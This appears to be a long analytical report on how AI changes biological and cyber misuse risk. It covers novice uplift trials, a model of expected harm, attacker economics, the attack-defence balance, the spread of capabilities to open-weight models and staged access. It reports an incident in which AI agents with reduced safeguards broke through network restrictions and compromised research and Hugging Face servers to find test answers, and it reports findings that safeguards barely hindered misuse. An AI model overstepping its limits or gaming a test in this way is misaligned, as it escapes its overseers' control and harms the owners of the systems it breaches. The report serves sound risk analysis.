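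The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore about 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56). If all 60 people had had a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who avoided or noticed bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory. Even so, a model could give much more uplift on this task without teaching anyone manual skills.

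### Novices on computer-based tasks

AI made a much larger difference when novices only had to work at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI, SecureBio and others, tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, some with time limits of up to 13 hours. Ten of the novices had no science background and alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and each worked in only one of the two conditions.

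AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.5 times as high. Zhang and colleagues call this "4.16 times more accurate", with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but their figure is a ratio of odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). The gain is large on either measure, although the novices still got most answers wrong with AI.

Novices with AI outscored experts without it on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. On a virology test, for example, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts scored 22%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so they might have done better with more time.

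The one exception to the gains from AI was a set of problems for which Zhang and colleagues gave participants the main research paper they needed. People with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%, a difference too small to be meaningful. Much of AI's benefit may come from finding the right source, in which case it helps people little if they already have it. This set also had technical problems, including instructions that accidentally left out a required section, so the result is only suggestive.

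AI alone often outscored novices using it. On a molecular biology test, AI alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. The main exception was a set of very hard general questions, where novices with AI outscored every model, though a few participants found some of those questions posted online, which may have helped them. About half of the participants with AI expressed uncertainty when comparing models' answers, and people who deferred to AI more tended to do better.

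About 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the safeguards barely hindered misuse. This conclusion may be too strong, because participants could have met refusals without mentioning them. The models also date from 2025, and Anthropic has since expanded its biological safeguards.

### How both results can hold

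The two studies measured different parts of the work. Suppose success requires both a correct plan and competent execution, and that AI raises the chance of a correct plan from 50% to 80% but leaves the chance of competent execution at 10%. The overall success rate then rises from 5% to 8%. In a group of 77 people, that means about six successes instead of four, a difference the Active Site trial could easily have missed. A test of planning alone would detect the 30-point improvement with far fewer people.

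Physical skill is only part of the explanation, since novices in the laboratory also made planning mistakes. They had to work out for themselves what to ask, and one bad answer could spoil weeks of work. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, gave their participants well-defined questions, and some participants had experience testing AI models. Novices in RAND's hacking trial and the university hacking competition also got less out of chatbots than the models could provide.

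*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) raises the possibility that a novice could design the work with AI and have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out, which neither study tested. The novice's lack of manual skill would then matter much less, and the results on computer-based tasks would be the better guide to what the novice could do. But the plan would also involve other people, who might notice something wrong.

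### Newer models

Four new leading models came out during the Active Site trial, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. One of the trial's authors, who wrote METR's account, put the trial's cost at $1.9 million and recommended running such trials about every six months. Active Site plans to repeat the trial. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed expected only modest progress. Their median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 one.

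Newer models may provide more uplift. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled people in the DNA task and handle poorly written questions better. A novice would still have to do the laboratory work, so these findings don't measure uplift.

The newer tests also cover more of what happens after an experiment goes wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which a model must interpret raw results from routine experiments. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, though the models still have weaknesses. In the Active Site trial, novices had to describe or show such results to a model, and they may not have known which details mattered.

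In 2026, Anthropic gave a written virology task to biologists who had doctorates but no weapons expertise. Those using Claude Mythos Preview scored 64% on average, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. Their work contained an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In a separate exercise on planning a catastrophic attack, Anthropic's expert graders found no plan that could credibly be carried out and also owed a great deal to the model.

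Anthropic has since become less confident that this help is limited. It believes that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though it judged that the model fell short of its threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September, reaches the same judgement about novel weapons and says that the model's weaknesses limit how well it can replace scarce experts. These are the company's own assessments and combine several kinds of test, but none of the results described here shows how much its models help with hands-on laboratory work.

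### Novices or experts?

Some people who study biological risk think novice uplift is the wrong thing to measure. Experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. By the time novices can complete dangerous work with AI in a trial, AI may have been helping trained people for years. In that case, a company that waits for evidence of novice uplift before strengthening its safeguards would act too late.

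Past attackers also had training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees working in its weapons programmes, and the FBI concluded that a senior biodefence researcher was behind the 2001 letter attacks in the United States. Aum's biological attacks failed, which suggests that a group with some expertise can still lack something important. AI might help such a group more than it would help a complete beginner.

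Novices far outnumber experts. Suppose one American in a million would try to kill large numbers of people if given the means. That would be about 300 people in the whole population, but only 0.2 among the some 200,000 with biology doctorates. Assuming every successful attack did the same damage, the experts would be the greater danger only if each were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice.

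That is possible if novices have almost no chance. If an expert had a 15% chance of success and a novice had a 1 in 10,000 chance, the two groups would be equally dangerous. AI could make novices ten times as dangerous by raising their chance from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, and no trial with 153 participants would detect the change. The calculation also assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to attack. There have been too few attacks to tell whether that is true, but the two historical cases give some reason to doubt it.

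The numbers argument is a good reason to keep measuring novice uplift, but it doesn't address the point about timing. Much less is known about uplift to experts. When Anthropic assessed Claude Sonnet 5, it judged that the model gave limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, but it was unsure how much the model might speed up people who already had expertise.

METR recommends piloting trials with experts now, although it expects them to be harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is hard to define in research that nobody has done before. Experts also differ more from one another than novices do, so two small groups might not be comparable. To address this, each expert could do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, with half of the experts using AI first. Researchers could then compare each person's two results without mistaking practice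 for uplift, a mistake that was possible in Meta's early hacking study.

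## What limits attacks once tools are available

The comparison of biology novices and experts multiplied the number of people who might attack by their chance of success. An estimate of harm also has to include how often each person tries and how much damage each successful attack does.

### A model of expected harm

$$\text{expected harm} = N \times a \times p \times h$$

Here $N$ is the number of people willing to attack, $a$ is the number of attempts each makes per year, $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $h$ is the average harm from a success.

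Suppose 1,000 people are willing to carry out some attack and together make 100 attempts a year. If 5% of attempts succeed, there are 5 successes a year. A tool that doubles the success rate raises this to 10. If the tool also makes the attack so easy that people try three times as often, there are 30. A trial that sets everyone the same task could measure the change in success rate, but not the change in how often people try.

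The four quantities also affect one another. Suppose the tool leaves the success rate of the first 1,000 people at 5% but attracts 1,000 newcomers, who try just as often and succeed 1% of the time. The number of attackers doubles, but successes rise only from 5 to 6.

### Estimates for real attacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses the same four factors to model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Its baseline comes mostly from incident data from before attackers widely used AI, and an expert reviewed each model.

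To estimate AI's effect, Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts about one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. The experts estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular hacking tasks, then discussed their reasons and revised their estimates. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an AI model, made the estimates by playing five different experts. The researchers combined the estimates by simulation to get a range of possible yearly losses for each scenario.

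The AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor to the change, and the simulated experts' reasons included the risk that police would detect the attackers and a lack of infrastructure. But frameworks such as ARTEX, which make repeated attempts much cheaper, came out after this work.

The results depend heavily on whose estimates are used. Human and simulated experts both assessed just one of the scenarios, ransomware, and the humans' estimates of the rise in losses were sometimes more than ten times as high. The models also leave out any new defences and assume attackers can get around an AI company's safeguards. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

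### Motive

Most people don't want to attack strangers. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, points out that even if there were two million attackers, the two billion people then online would outnumber them a thousand to one. This helps explain why most people who ignore security advice come to no harm.

AI doesn't give anyone a reason to attack, but an easy tool can bring in people whose reasons were too weak to justify months of learning. Booters, for example, drew in gamers who wanted to knock an opponent offline. The effect should be largest for petty attacks, because grudges and curiosity are common. Very few people want to kill many people, so an easier way to do it would attract fewer new attackers, though each could do far more damage.

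AI could also take away people's legitimate work and so make more of them willing to carry out attacks. Hughes and colleagues found growing anxiety about job losses on cybercrime forums from mid-2025, including a complaint from a freelance web developer who could no longer find clients. Such complaints are weak evidence that losing work has pushed programmers towards crime.

### Fear of arrest

According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, people are far more likely to leave cybercrime because of burnout than because of the justice system. Fear of arrest may still matter by keeping people from starting, since those people would not be among the ones who leave. British adverts warning that booters were illegal seem to have worked mainly on newcomers.

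AI does little to remove the fear of being caught. It can help a novice break in without teaching them how to avoid being traced, and the teenage suspects in Japan were apparently caught even though their attacks succeeded. A company that hosts a model may also have a record of what the attacker asked for.

Each additional attempt also adds to an attacker's risk of arrest. If every attempt carried an independent 1% chance of arrest, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of being arrested over 10 attempts and about a 63% chance over 100. But the chance per attempt could fall if attacks increased faster than police could investigate them, and it is already very low for attackers in countries that don't cooperate with the victim's police.

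### The labour of running attacks

For *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues interviewed people who ran booters and studied discussions on underground forums. These operators spent most of their time on maintenance and support. The largest booters needed dozens of servers, which somebody had to rent and configure, and then replace if a hosting company banned them. Few competent people were willing to do this work, and a booter could quickly lose its reputation and customers if one left. The work also taught few advanced skills.

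A free tool still has to be configured and maintained. Zeus, a program for stealing from online bank accounts, originally sold for several thousand dollars a copy. After its source code leaked, the program itself no longer had a market, so sellers charged a monthly fee to configure and maintain it for people who couldn't do so themselves.

The people behind the 2016 Uber breach had far more access than they could use. In *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, Sanabria (2026) describes how two criminals hired a programmer to write a script that checked which leaked passwords still worked on the code-sharing site GitHub. It found more than 100,000 working credentials. The criminals ranked the companies these belonged to by website popularity, and Uber ranked first. Besides Uber's, they used only one other set of credentials before they were arrested.

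Sanabria concludes that there were too many easy targets for the number of attackers. The two might have used many more credentials if they had not been arrested, but even at one company a day, 100,000 companies would have taken them more than 270 years.

Sanabria argues that agents now supply the missing labour. He cites research by the consulting firm NorForge, which found installations of Cairn, the free attack framework, that criminals had left open to the internet. Some had given it goals as vague as "fetch crypto", and it still found cryptocurrency and credit cards. About 90% of the attempts failed, and the average cost was $4.17 per target, or about $50 per success. The case shows that an agent can sometimes succeed without expert guidance, although experts may have written the vague instructions.

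At $4.17 per target, running an agent against 100,000 targets would cost about $417,000, more than most petty criminals could afford. Running it against 1,000 would cost about $4,200 and, at NorForge's success rate, would produce more than 80 successes with very little human work, though the rate might be much lower against better-defended targets.

Agents are less obviously able to replace the people who keep a criminal service running. Forum users warned one another that AI-written code might run quickly at first but cause trouble later, because its owner doesn't understand it. Hughes and colleagues found that AI was changing cybercrime most where the work was already heavily automated, such as running networks of fake social media accounts. They describe the "boring" work of administration, dealing with customers and collecting money as a major barrier to growth. If agents become reliable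 enough to do that work, a few skilled people could run much larger operations.

### The difficulty of making money

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2013) offers an economic explanation for why so many possible attacks never happen. An attack on many people has to make money on average, after paying for the attempts that fail. Knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally let a thief into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the thief would gain. The paper concludes that many attacks can't be made profitable even when many of the potential victims would be profitable individually.

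The difficulty is in finding those victims. Suppose an attack requires work on each person, only 1 person in 10,000 would be a profitable victim, and the attacker needs 1 success in 20 to cover the costs. Herley shows that the attacker then needs a sign that is about

$$\frac{1/20}{1/10{,}000} = 500$$

times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else. For comparison, by Herley's figures, a mammogram is positive about 14 times as often in women who have breast cancer as in women who don't. The attacker can look for a rarer and more reliable sign, but will then miss most of the profitable victims.

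AI weakens this limit by reducing the cost of each attempt. If it cut the cost to a tenth, the attacker would need only 1 success in 200 to break even, and the sign would have to be only 50 times as common. If it cut the cost to a five-hundredth, the attacker could break even by attacking everyone. In 2016, Herley classed personalised phishing as an attack that requires effort for each victim, but AI has since made tailored emails very cheap to write.

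Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, apply similar reasoning to software. They calculate an attack's value as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and writing an exploit. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less, so attackers have concentrated on popular software. Suppose an attacker can make $2 from each of 10,000 users. The attacker loses $30,000 if the exploit costs $50,000, but makes $15,000 if AI reduces that cost to $5,000.

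AI could also increase the profit per victim. Ransomware groups make much the same threat to everyone because studying each victim's files takes too long. A model could read the files and adapt the demand. The attackers Carlini and colleagues consider are capable criminal groups that already run ransomware or large phishing campaigns. Cheaper attacks may therefore help these groups before they help novices, who might not know how to collect the money.

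Collecting the money can be the hardest part of stealing from bank accounts. A bank can reverse most fraudulent transfers once someone notices them, so thieves use "money mules", people who receive stolen money and send it on in a form the bank can't recover. Because each mule is useful only once or twice, Herley thinks the supply of mules limits this kind of theft more than the supply of passwords does. AI might help write the messages that recruit mules, but it can't easily replace people with bank accounts.

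Extortionists don't need mules if the victim pays in cryptocurrency, because no bank can reverse the payment. Sanabria mentions one criminal group that made $200 million in six months. Collecting money is also no obstacle for someone who wants to spy, embarrass a company or deface a website, because that person may only need to get in.

### Does AI favour attack or defence?

In *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict*, Maschmeyer (2026) argues that AI will help defenders more than attackers. Attackers have to deceive people and systems, while defenders have to detect the deception, and he thinks current AI models are much better at detection. He accepts that AI lets attackers do more with less effort, but doubts that it makes them better at getting into a chosen system and achieving their goal unnoticed. The most skilled attackers might even be less likely to succeed with AI, because models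 make mistakes and use familiar methods. He expects defenders to gain in both respects, especially large organisations, which have more data for a model to analyse.

He supports this with several cases. An AI system called Xbow topped a public ranking of people who report software flaws, but mostly by finding many fairly basic ones. The Chinese state group that automated its work with Claude failed against most of its targets. Hackers sent more than 1,000 prompts to AI models while stealing 150 gigabytes of data from Mexico's government, but a month earlier a different group had stolen more than 15 times as much without AI.

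These cases are better evidence about attackers who need to reach one particular target than about thieves who will accept any victim, because a high failure rate matters much less to the thieves. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of an attacker's exploits fail because a model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value. The amount of data stolen is also a poor measure of how difficult an attack was.

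Events since April 2026 have weakened the claim that models struggle to produce original attacks. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents, running with reduced safeguards, were looking for the answers to a test. They exploited previously unknown flaws to get past network restrictions, then compromised OpenAI's research systems and servers at the AI company Hugging Face. The breaches at the CIA and FBI also show that large budgets don't guarantee protection from attackers with AI, though those attackers might have got in without it. Maschmeyer's point about deception has held up better, since ARTEX does little to hide its activity.

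In the rest of their study, Heldt and colleagues tested attack and repair directly by giving AI agents paired tasks, one to exploit a flaw and the other to fix it without breaking the software. Published answers could have inflated the scores, so the researchers used five software environments whose flaws had no published solutions. Some of the flaws were real ones that the researchers had reported privately and that were still unpatched.

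Agents scored higher on attack in three of the five environments and higher on repair in the other two. In the environment with the widest gap, they scored 0.60 on attack and 0.08 on repair, on a scale from 0 to 1. The two scores have different success criteria, so the gaps are only a rough guide to whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

The researchers also tested three AI systems on 209 flaws that were already public.

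| AI system | Successful attacks | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 |

GPT-5.3-Codex is the only model that did better at repair than at attack, and the difference could be due to chance. In the same agent framework, the newer GPT-5.5 made 40 more successful attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only 3 more successful repairs. If other models follow this pattern, progress could help attackers more than defenders, but two models are too few to establish a trend. On a separate set of cryptographic tasks, agents did better at repair than at attack.

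Some repairs also stopped only the attack the agent knew about. In 92 of 524 tests run after the original exploit had stopped working, including tests of unfinished repairs, a different exploit succeeded. Agents were also too confident in their work. In 9 of 12 cases where an agent said it had completely fixed a nonpublic flaw, it got less than full marks.

An attacking agent won 115 of the 117 rounds in which it responded to a defending agent's code change. But the attacker could read the repair, and it also won if the repair broke the software. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they aren't 117 independent tests. The results are good evidence that an agent's repair needs further testing, but they don't show that AI attackers would beat AI defenders 98% of the time in real networks. Real defenders can also block suspicious traffic, disconnect a machine or ask a person to check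 a patch.

All of the study's data come from agents working alone, and the results vary too much between flaws and models to show that either side has a general advantage.

### Slow patching by small organisations

A patch protects an organisation only after someone installs it, which took organisations in Kenna Security's study nearly two months on average. Maschmeyer's argument depends on faster patching, and he expects small organisations without good defences to suffer most from AI-assisted attacks.

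Even if AI speeds up attackers and software makers equally, a small firm can become less safe if it installs patches no faster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without AI a software maker issues a patch 10 days after a flaw becomes public and attackers have a working exploit after 20. The firm installs the patch 50 days after its release, so attackers can use the exploit from day 20 to day 60, or 40 days. With AI, the patch arrives after 1 day and the exploit after 2, but the firm still takes 50 days to install the patch. Attackers can now use the exploit from day 2 to day 51, or 49 days.

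A large company might avoid the problem by installing patches faster too. If AI cuts its installation time from 5 days to half a day, the company finishes before the attackers have an exploit in both cases.

In Murray and colleagues' modelled ransomware scenarios, AI greatly increased the number of successful attacks on small companies but only modestly increased the number on large ones. These figures come from expert and simulated opinion, so they add little independent evidence. The economic argument is a further reason for concern about small organisations, since some may have escaped attack only because they weren't worth an attacker's time.

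Small organisations are safer when someone else can install the fix for them, much as websites could protect their users from Firesheep. A firm that keeps its email on a large provider's servers gets patches without doing anything, while one that runs its own old mail server has to find someone to update it.

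## How fast restricted AI capabilities spread

Small organisations that patch slowly are safer if attackers have to wait for the best AI models. Developers can restrict who uses a new model, but the restriction loses its effect over time because computing gets cheaper, better training methods need less of it, and rivals catch up, some of whom publish open-weight models.

### The access and performance effects

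Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two results of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model with a given ability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the leading developers, can train a better model for the same money. In their notation,

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

where $i$ is the money spent on computing, $f_h$ converts money into a number of calculations, and $f_a$ converts those calculations into the model's performance, $p$. Both functions improve over time. A fixed performance therefore costs less each year (the access effect), and a fixed budget buys more performance (the performance effect).

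Dangerous abilities therefore usually appear first in the models of the biggest spenders, who have something better by the time smaller developers catch up. But a better model stops helping once performance on a task reaches its ceiling, and some attacks have a low ceiling. The FortiGate attacker, for example, got in with weak passwords, which would have worked no better with a stronger model. Todd Hemmen, an FBI official quoted in Open Source For You's *FBI Flags Open Source AI As Emerging Cyber Threat*, said that less capable models, including open-source ones, can find and exploit flaws in ways similar to Anthropic's Mythos.

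Past training costs suggest how fast restricted AI capabilities could spread. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power available per dollar doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the computing needed for this task every nine months. Together, these trends would halve the cost about every six and a half months, bringing $1,000 down to about $6 in four years, close to the actual $5.

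At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would need almost two years to match the leader's current capabilities, and one with a hundredth would need about three and a half. These figures are old and come from image recognition, so they are only a rough guide to current models. But they suggest that falling costs alone would spread a capability to individuals quite slowly. An open-weight release spreads it much faster, because one company pays for the training and everybody else can use the trained model.

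### Growth in hacking ability

Researchers often measure a model's hacking ability by its "time horizon", which is how long human experts take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Stricter versions use an 80% success rate.

The safety research company Lyptus Research tested AI models' offensive cyber capabilities in a study with 291 tasks and ten security professionals. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the study found that the 50% horizon, the length of task, measured in expert working time, that a model can complete half the time, had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February 2026, could do tasks that take an expert about three hours.

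Other estimates of the doubling time are similar. Peters (2025) found about five months in *extending cyber task horizons*. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated eight months in November 2025 and lowered that to 4.7 months in February 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model is left out.

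The horizons themselves are much less comparable. Peters measured six minutes for the best models of June 2025. Reaching Lyptus's three hours eight months later would require a doubling about every seven weeks, far faster than either study found. The gap probably arises because the two studies used different tasks and test conditions. Trends within a single study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

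Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026, did better than AISI's trend predicted. Epoch AI's *are mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combines about fifteen tests and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. AISI could no longer measure the models' time horizons well, because only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more and both models solved nearly all of them. AISI did not know whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

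### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measure how far an open-weight model lags by finding the closed model it most resembles and comparing their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) found a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The newest comparison is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026). Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's combined index instead.

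| Estimate | Open-weight model | Closed models with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Under 7 months |
| CAISI, hacking tests | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
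| Lyptus, reported by The Decoder | Open models in general | – | 5.7 months |
| Barry, combined index | GLM-5.3 | Frontier of March to April 2026 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026, weights in November) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) | 4–5 months |

Epoch AI's gap looks longer partly because Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count back from late October rather than from GLM-5.3's release. They give GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The Chinese company Z.ai had launched GLM-5.3 by mid-August, so the gap between releases was only about four or five months. Both figures are useful. The gap between releases measures how long a new capability stays restricted, while Epoch AI's figure measures how far behind a user of the best open-weight model was on a given day. Some of the index's scores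 also rest on only a few tests.

These figures apply only to hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 matched a February model at hacking but only a December 2025 model overall.

A gap of a few months can also mean a large difference in what models can do. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) tested Kimi K3, a new open-weight model, on 41 flaws in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser. The best closed models produced an exploit that could run an attacker's own code in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 produced none. On a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours, the best closed models completed 28.5 of the 32 steps on average, Kimi K3 completed 17 and GLM-5.2 completed 11. But Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, which could be enough for an attacker with many targets.

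The security company Irregular found the same pattern in a different test. At the end of 2025, no publicly evaluated model could solve any part of the test. Closed models began solving parts of it early in 2026, and Kimi K3 did so that summer. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* says the strongest closed models remained more reliable than Kimi K3 over long operations.

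In July, AISI warned that it couldn't tell from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security, though neither model completed the hardest one. So the spring jump seems to have added little to the time open-weight models take to catch up.

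### What a six-month gap means

If the time horizon doubles every $D$ months and open-weight models are $L$ months behind, they can do tasks that are $2^{-L/D}$ times as long as those the best closed models can do. With Lyptus's doubling time and a gap of six months, that is

$$2^{-6/5.7} \approx 0.48$$

or about half as long. When the best closed models can do three-hour tasks, open-weight models can do tasks of just under an hour and a half. A year later, at the same rate, the figures would be about 13 hours and 6 hours. The performance effect keeps the leaders ahead, while the access effect gives anyone with an open-weight model twice what the best closed models could do a year before.

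The calculation assumes that both kinds of model improve at the same steady rate, but the jump in April 2026 shows that closed models do not improve steadily. It also assumes that real targets resemble the test tasks, most of which have no defenders, and that everyone lets a model work for the same amount of time.

That last assumption matters a great deal. Lyptus normally limited each task to two million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes). When it allowed GPT-5.3-Codex ten million, the horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. An attacker might therefore make up for a six-month gap by paying to run an open-weight model for longer, if such models gain as much from extra tokens.

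### Falling prices

That extra time is often cheap. AISI used the developers' advertised prices to compare costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28.

DeepSeek's model was less of a bargain on harder work. A full run on the simulated company network cost $1.19 instead of about $85, but the model didn't get as far. Price matters most to attackers with easy targets, which may help explain why DeepSeek is popular among those using ARTEX. *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reports that researchers are increasingly worried about cheaper models, even though the most advanced ones get most of the attention.

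Strong open-weight models are not expensive either. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro on AISI's new networks cost about $42 (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). Closed models can also be affordable, since all the attempts in RAND's retest cost less than $20 in total. Getting access to a capable model is therefore a bigger obstacle for a serious criminal than paying for it.

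### Staged access

Developers try to control access to restricted capabilities in stages. Vetted users get a model with fewer restrictions, while everyone else gets a version with stronger safeguards or has to wait. Developers vet users because they can't always judge from the request alone, since a penetration tester and a thief may ask for exactly the same exploit.

Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. In November 2026 it released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to the other version, Claude Mythos 5.2.

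OpenAI similarly released GPT-5.5 Cyber only to security professionals, in a limited preview, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says both companies require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws.

Z.ai took the same approach with GLM-5.3 but for a much shorter time, testing it with vetted security partners for two weeks before publishing the weights. Two weeks may be enough to discover how dangerous a model is, but few organisations could find and fix their security flaws in that time.

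### Does delay help defenders?

Pilz and colleagues argue that how well society can prepare for a dangerous ability depends largely on how long it takes to spread after it is discovered. Leading developers can use that time to warn governments and to find flaws with their stronger models before attackers can exploit them with weaker ones. This works only where defence is possible. A model that helps design a toxic agent may not help anyone find a cure, so Pilz and colleagues think some abilities, particularly in biotechnology, may be too dangerous to let spread at all.

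In cybersecurity, defenders have made some use of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, say that Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before a comparable open-weight model arrived. They work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that its restrictions were worthwhile, but Mosk's findings on large companies with early access also suggest that defenders used the time.

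But slow patching uses up much of a head start. GLM-5.3 arrived roughly 135 days after Mythos Preview. Organisations in Kenna Security's study took about 60 days on average to install a patch, which would leave about 75 days to find a flaw and write the fix. Flaws that defenders found in the last two months would still have been open on many computers when GLM-5.3 arrived. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that, for six releases of Firefox, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each.

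Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, questioned whether the delay was necessary. In early autumn he wrote that if Mythos had leaked as an open-weight model in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", because little seemed to have changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release. By the end of October, after a run of critical flaws in widely used software, he still largely held this view but had become nervous about it (Lambert, 2026, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*). He wrote that "fine" may be the wrong word for an expensive change in how companies maintain software, and that an exploit is only one step in an attack.

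His evidence can't settle the question. If the head start worked, defenders would have fixed many of the flaws GLM-5.3 could find before attackers got the model, which would explain its quiet first month. A leak in April would not have given defenders that time. One month is also a short test, since victims may take longer to discover or report an intrusion.

Vetting may also favour large organisations. A software company with a security team can document who will use the model and why, and has people ready to act on the results. A volunteer who maintains a free program, or a small firm's only technician, may not apply. They still benefit when a vetted supplier fixes software they use, but nobody else will check their settings and forgotten servers. A developer that admits only large customers would leave out many of the defenders who most need help.

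An open-weight release gives those defenders the tool without making them apply for it. They can also run it privately, so they don't have to send details of their weaknesses to an AI company. But attackers get the same model at the same time, and the developer can no longer monitor its use, ban accounts or withdraw it. Rules such as China's draft export controls may affect later releases, but they can't recall copies that people already have, a problem ARTEX's author also faced.

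Restricting a new model can still give defenders several months, because the best closed models are that far ahead of open-weight ones. In July, that lead was the difference between about 20 full exploits and none. How much time defenders get depends on whichever capable developer is quickest to publish its weights, which the companies that restrict their own models can't control. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes the Five Eyes intelligence alliance as believing that it's no longer possible to limit AI's offensive abilities to well-meaning users, and agrees. That is right about abilities already in open-weight models.

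## Criminal law on making and sharing attack tools

Nobody can recall attack software once it is public, but a state can still punish the people who made or shared it. Deciding which of them to punish is difficult because a penetration tester and a thief may run the same program in the same way. If a law banned every program that can break into a computer, it would criminalize people who secure networks. Limiting the ban to programs with no legitimate use would miss many of the tools that criminals rely on, including Cobalt Strike.

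Most laws therefore also consider why someone made the program, what they intended or knew, or how others were likely to use it.

| Law | Programs covered | What the accused must have intended or known |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest Convention, Article 6; EU Directive 2013/40, Article 7; UN cybercrime convention, Article 11 | Those designed or adapted primarily for computer crime | Intent that someone use the program for such a crime |
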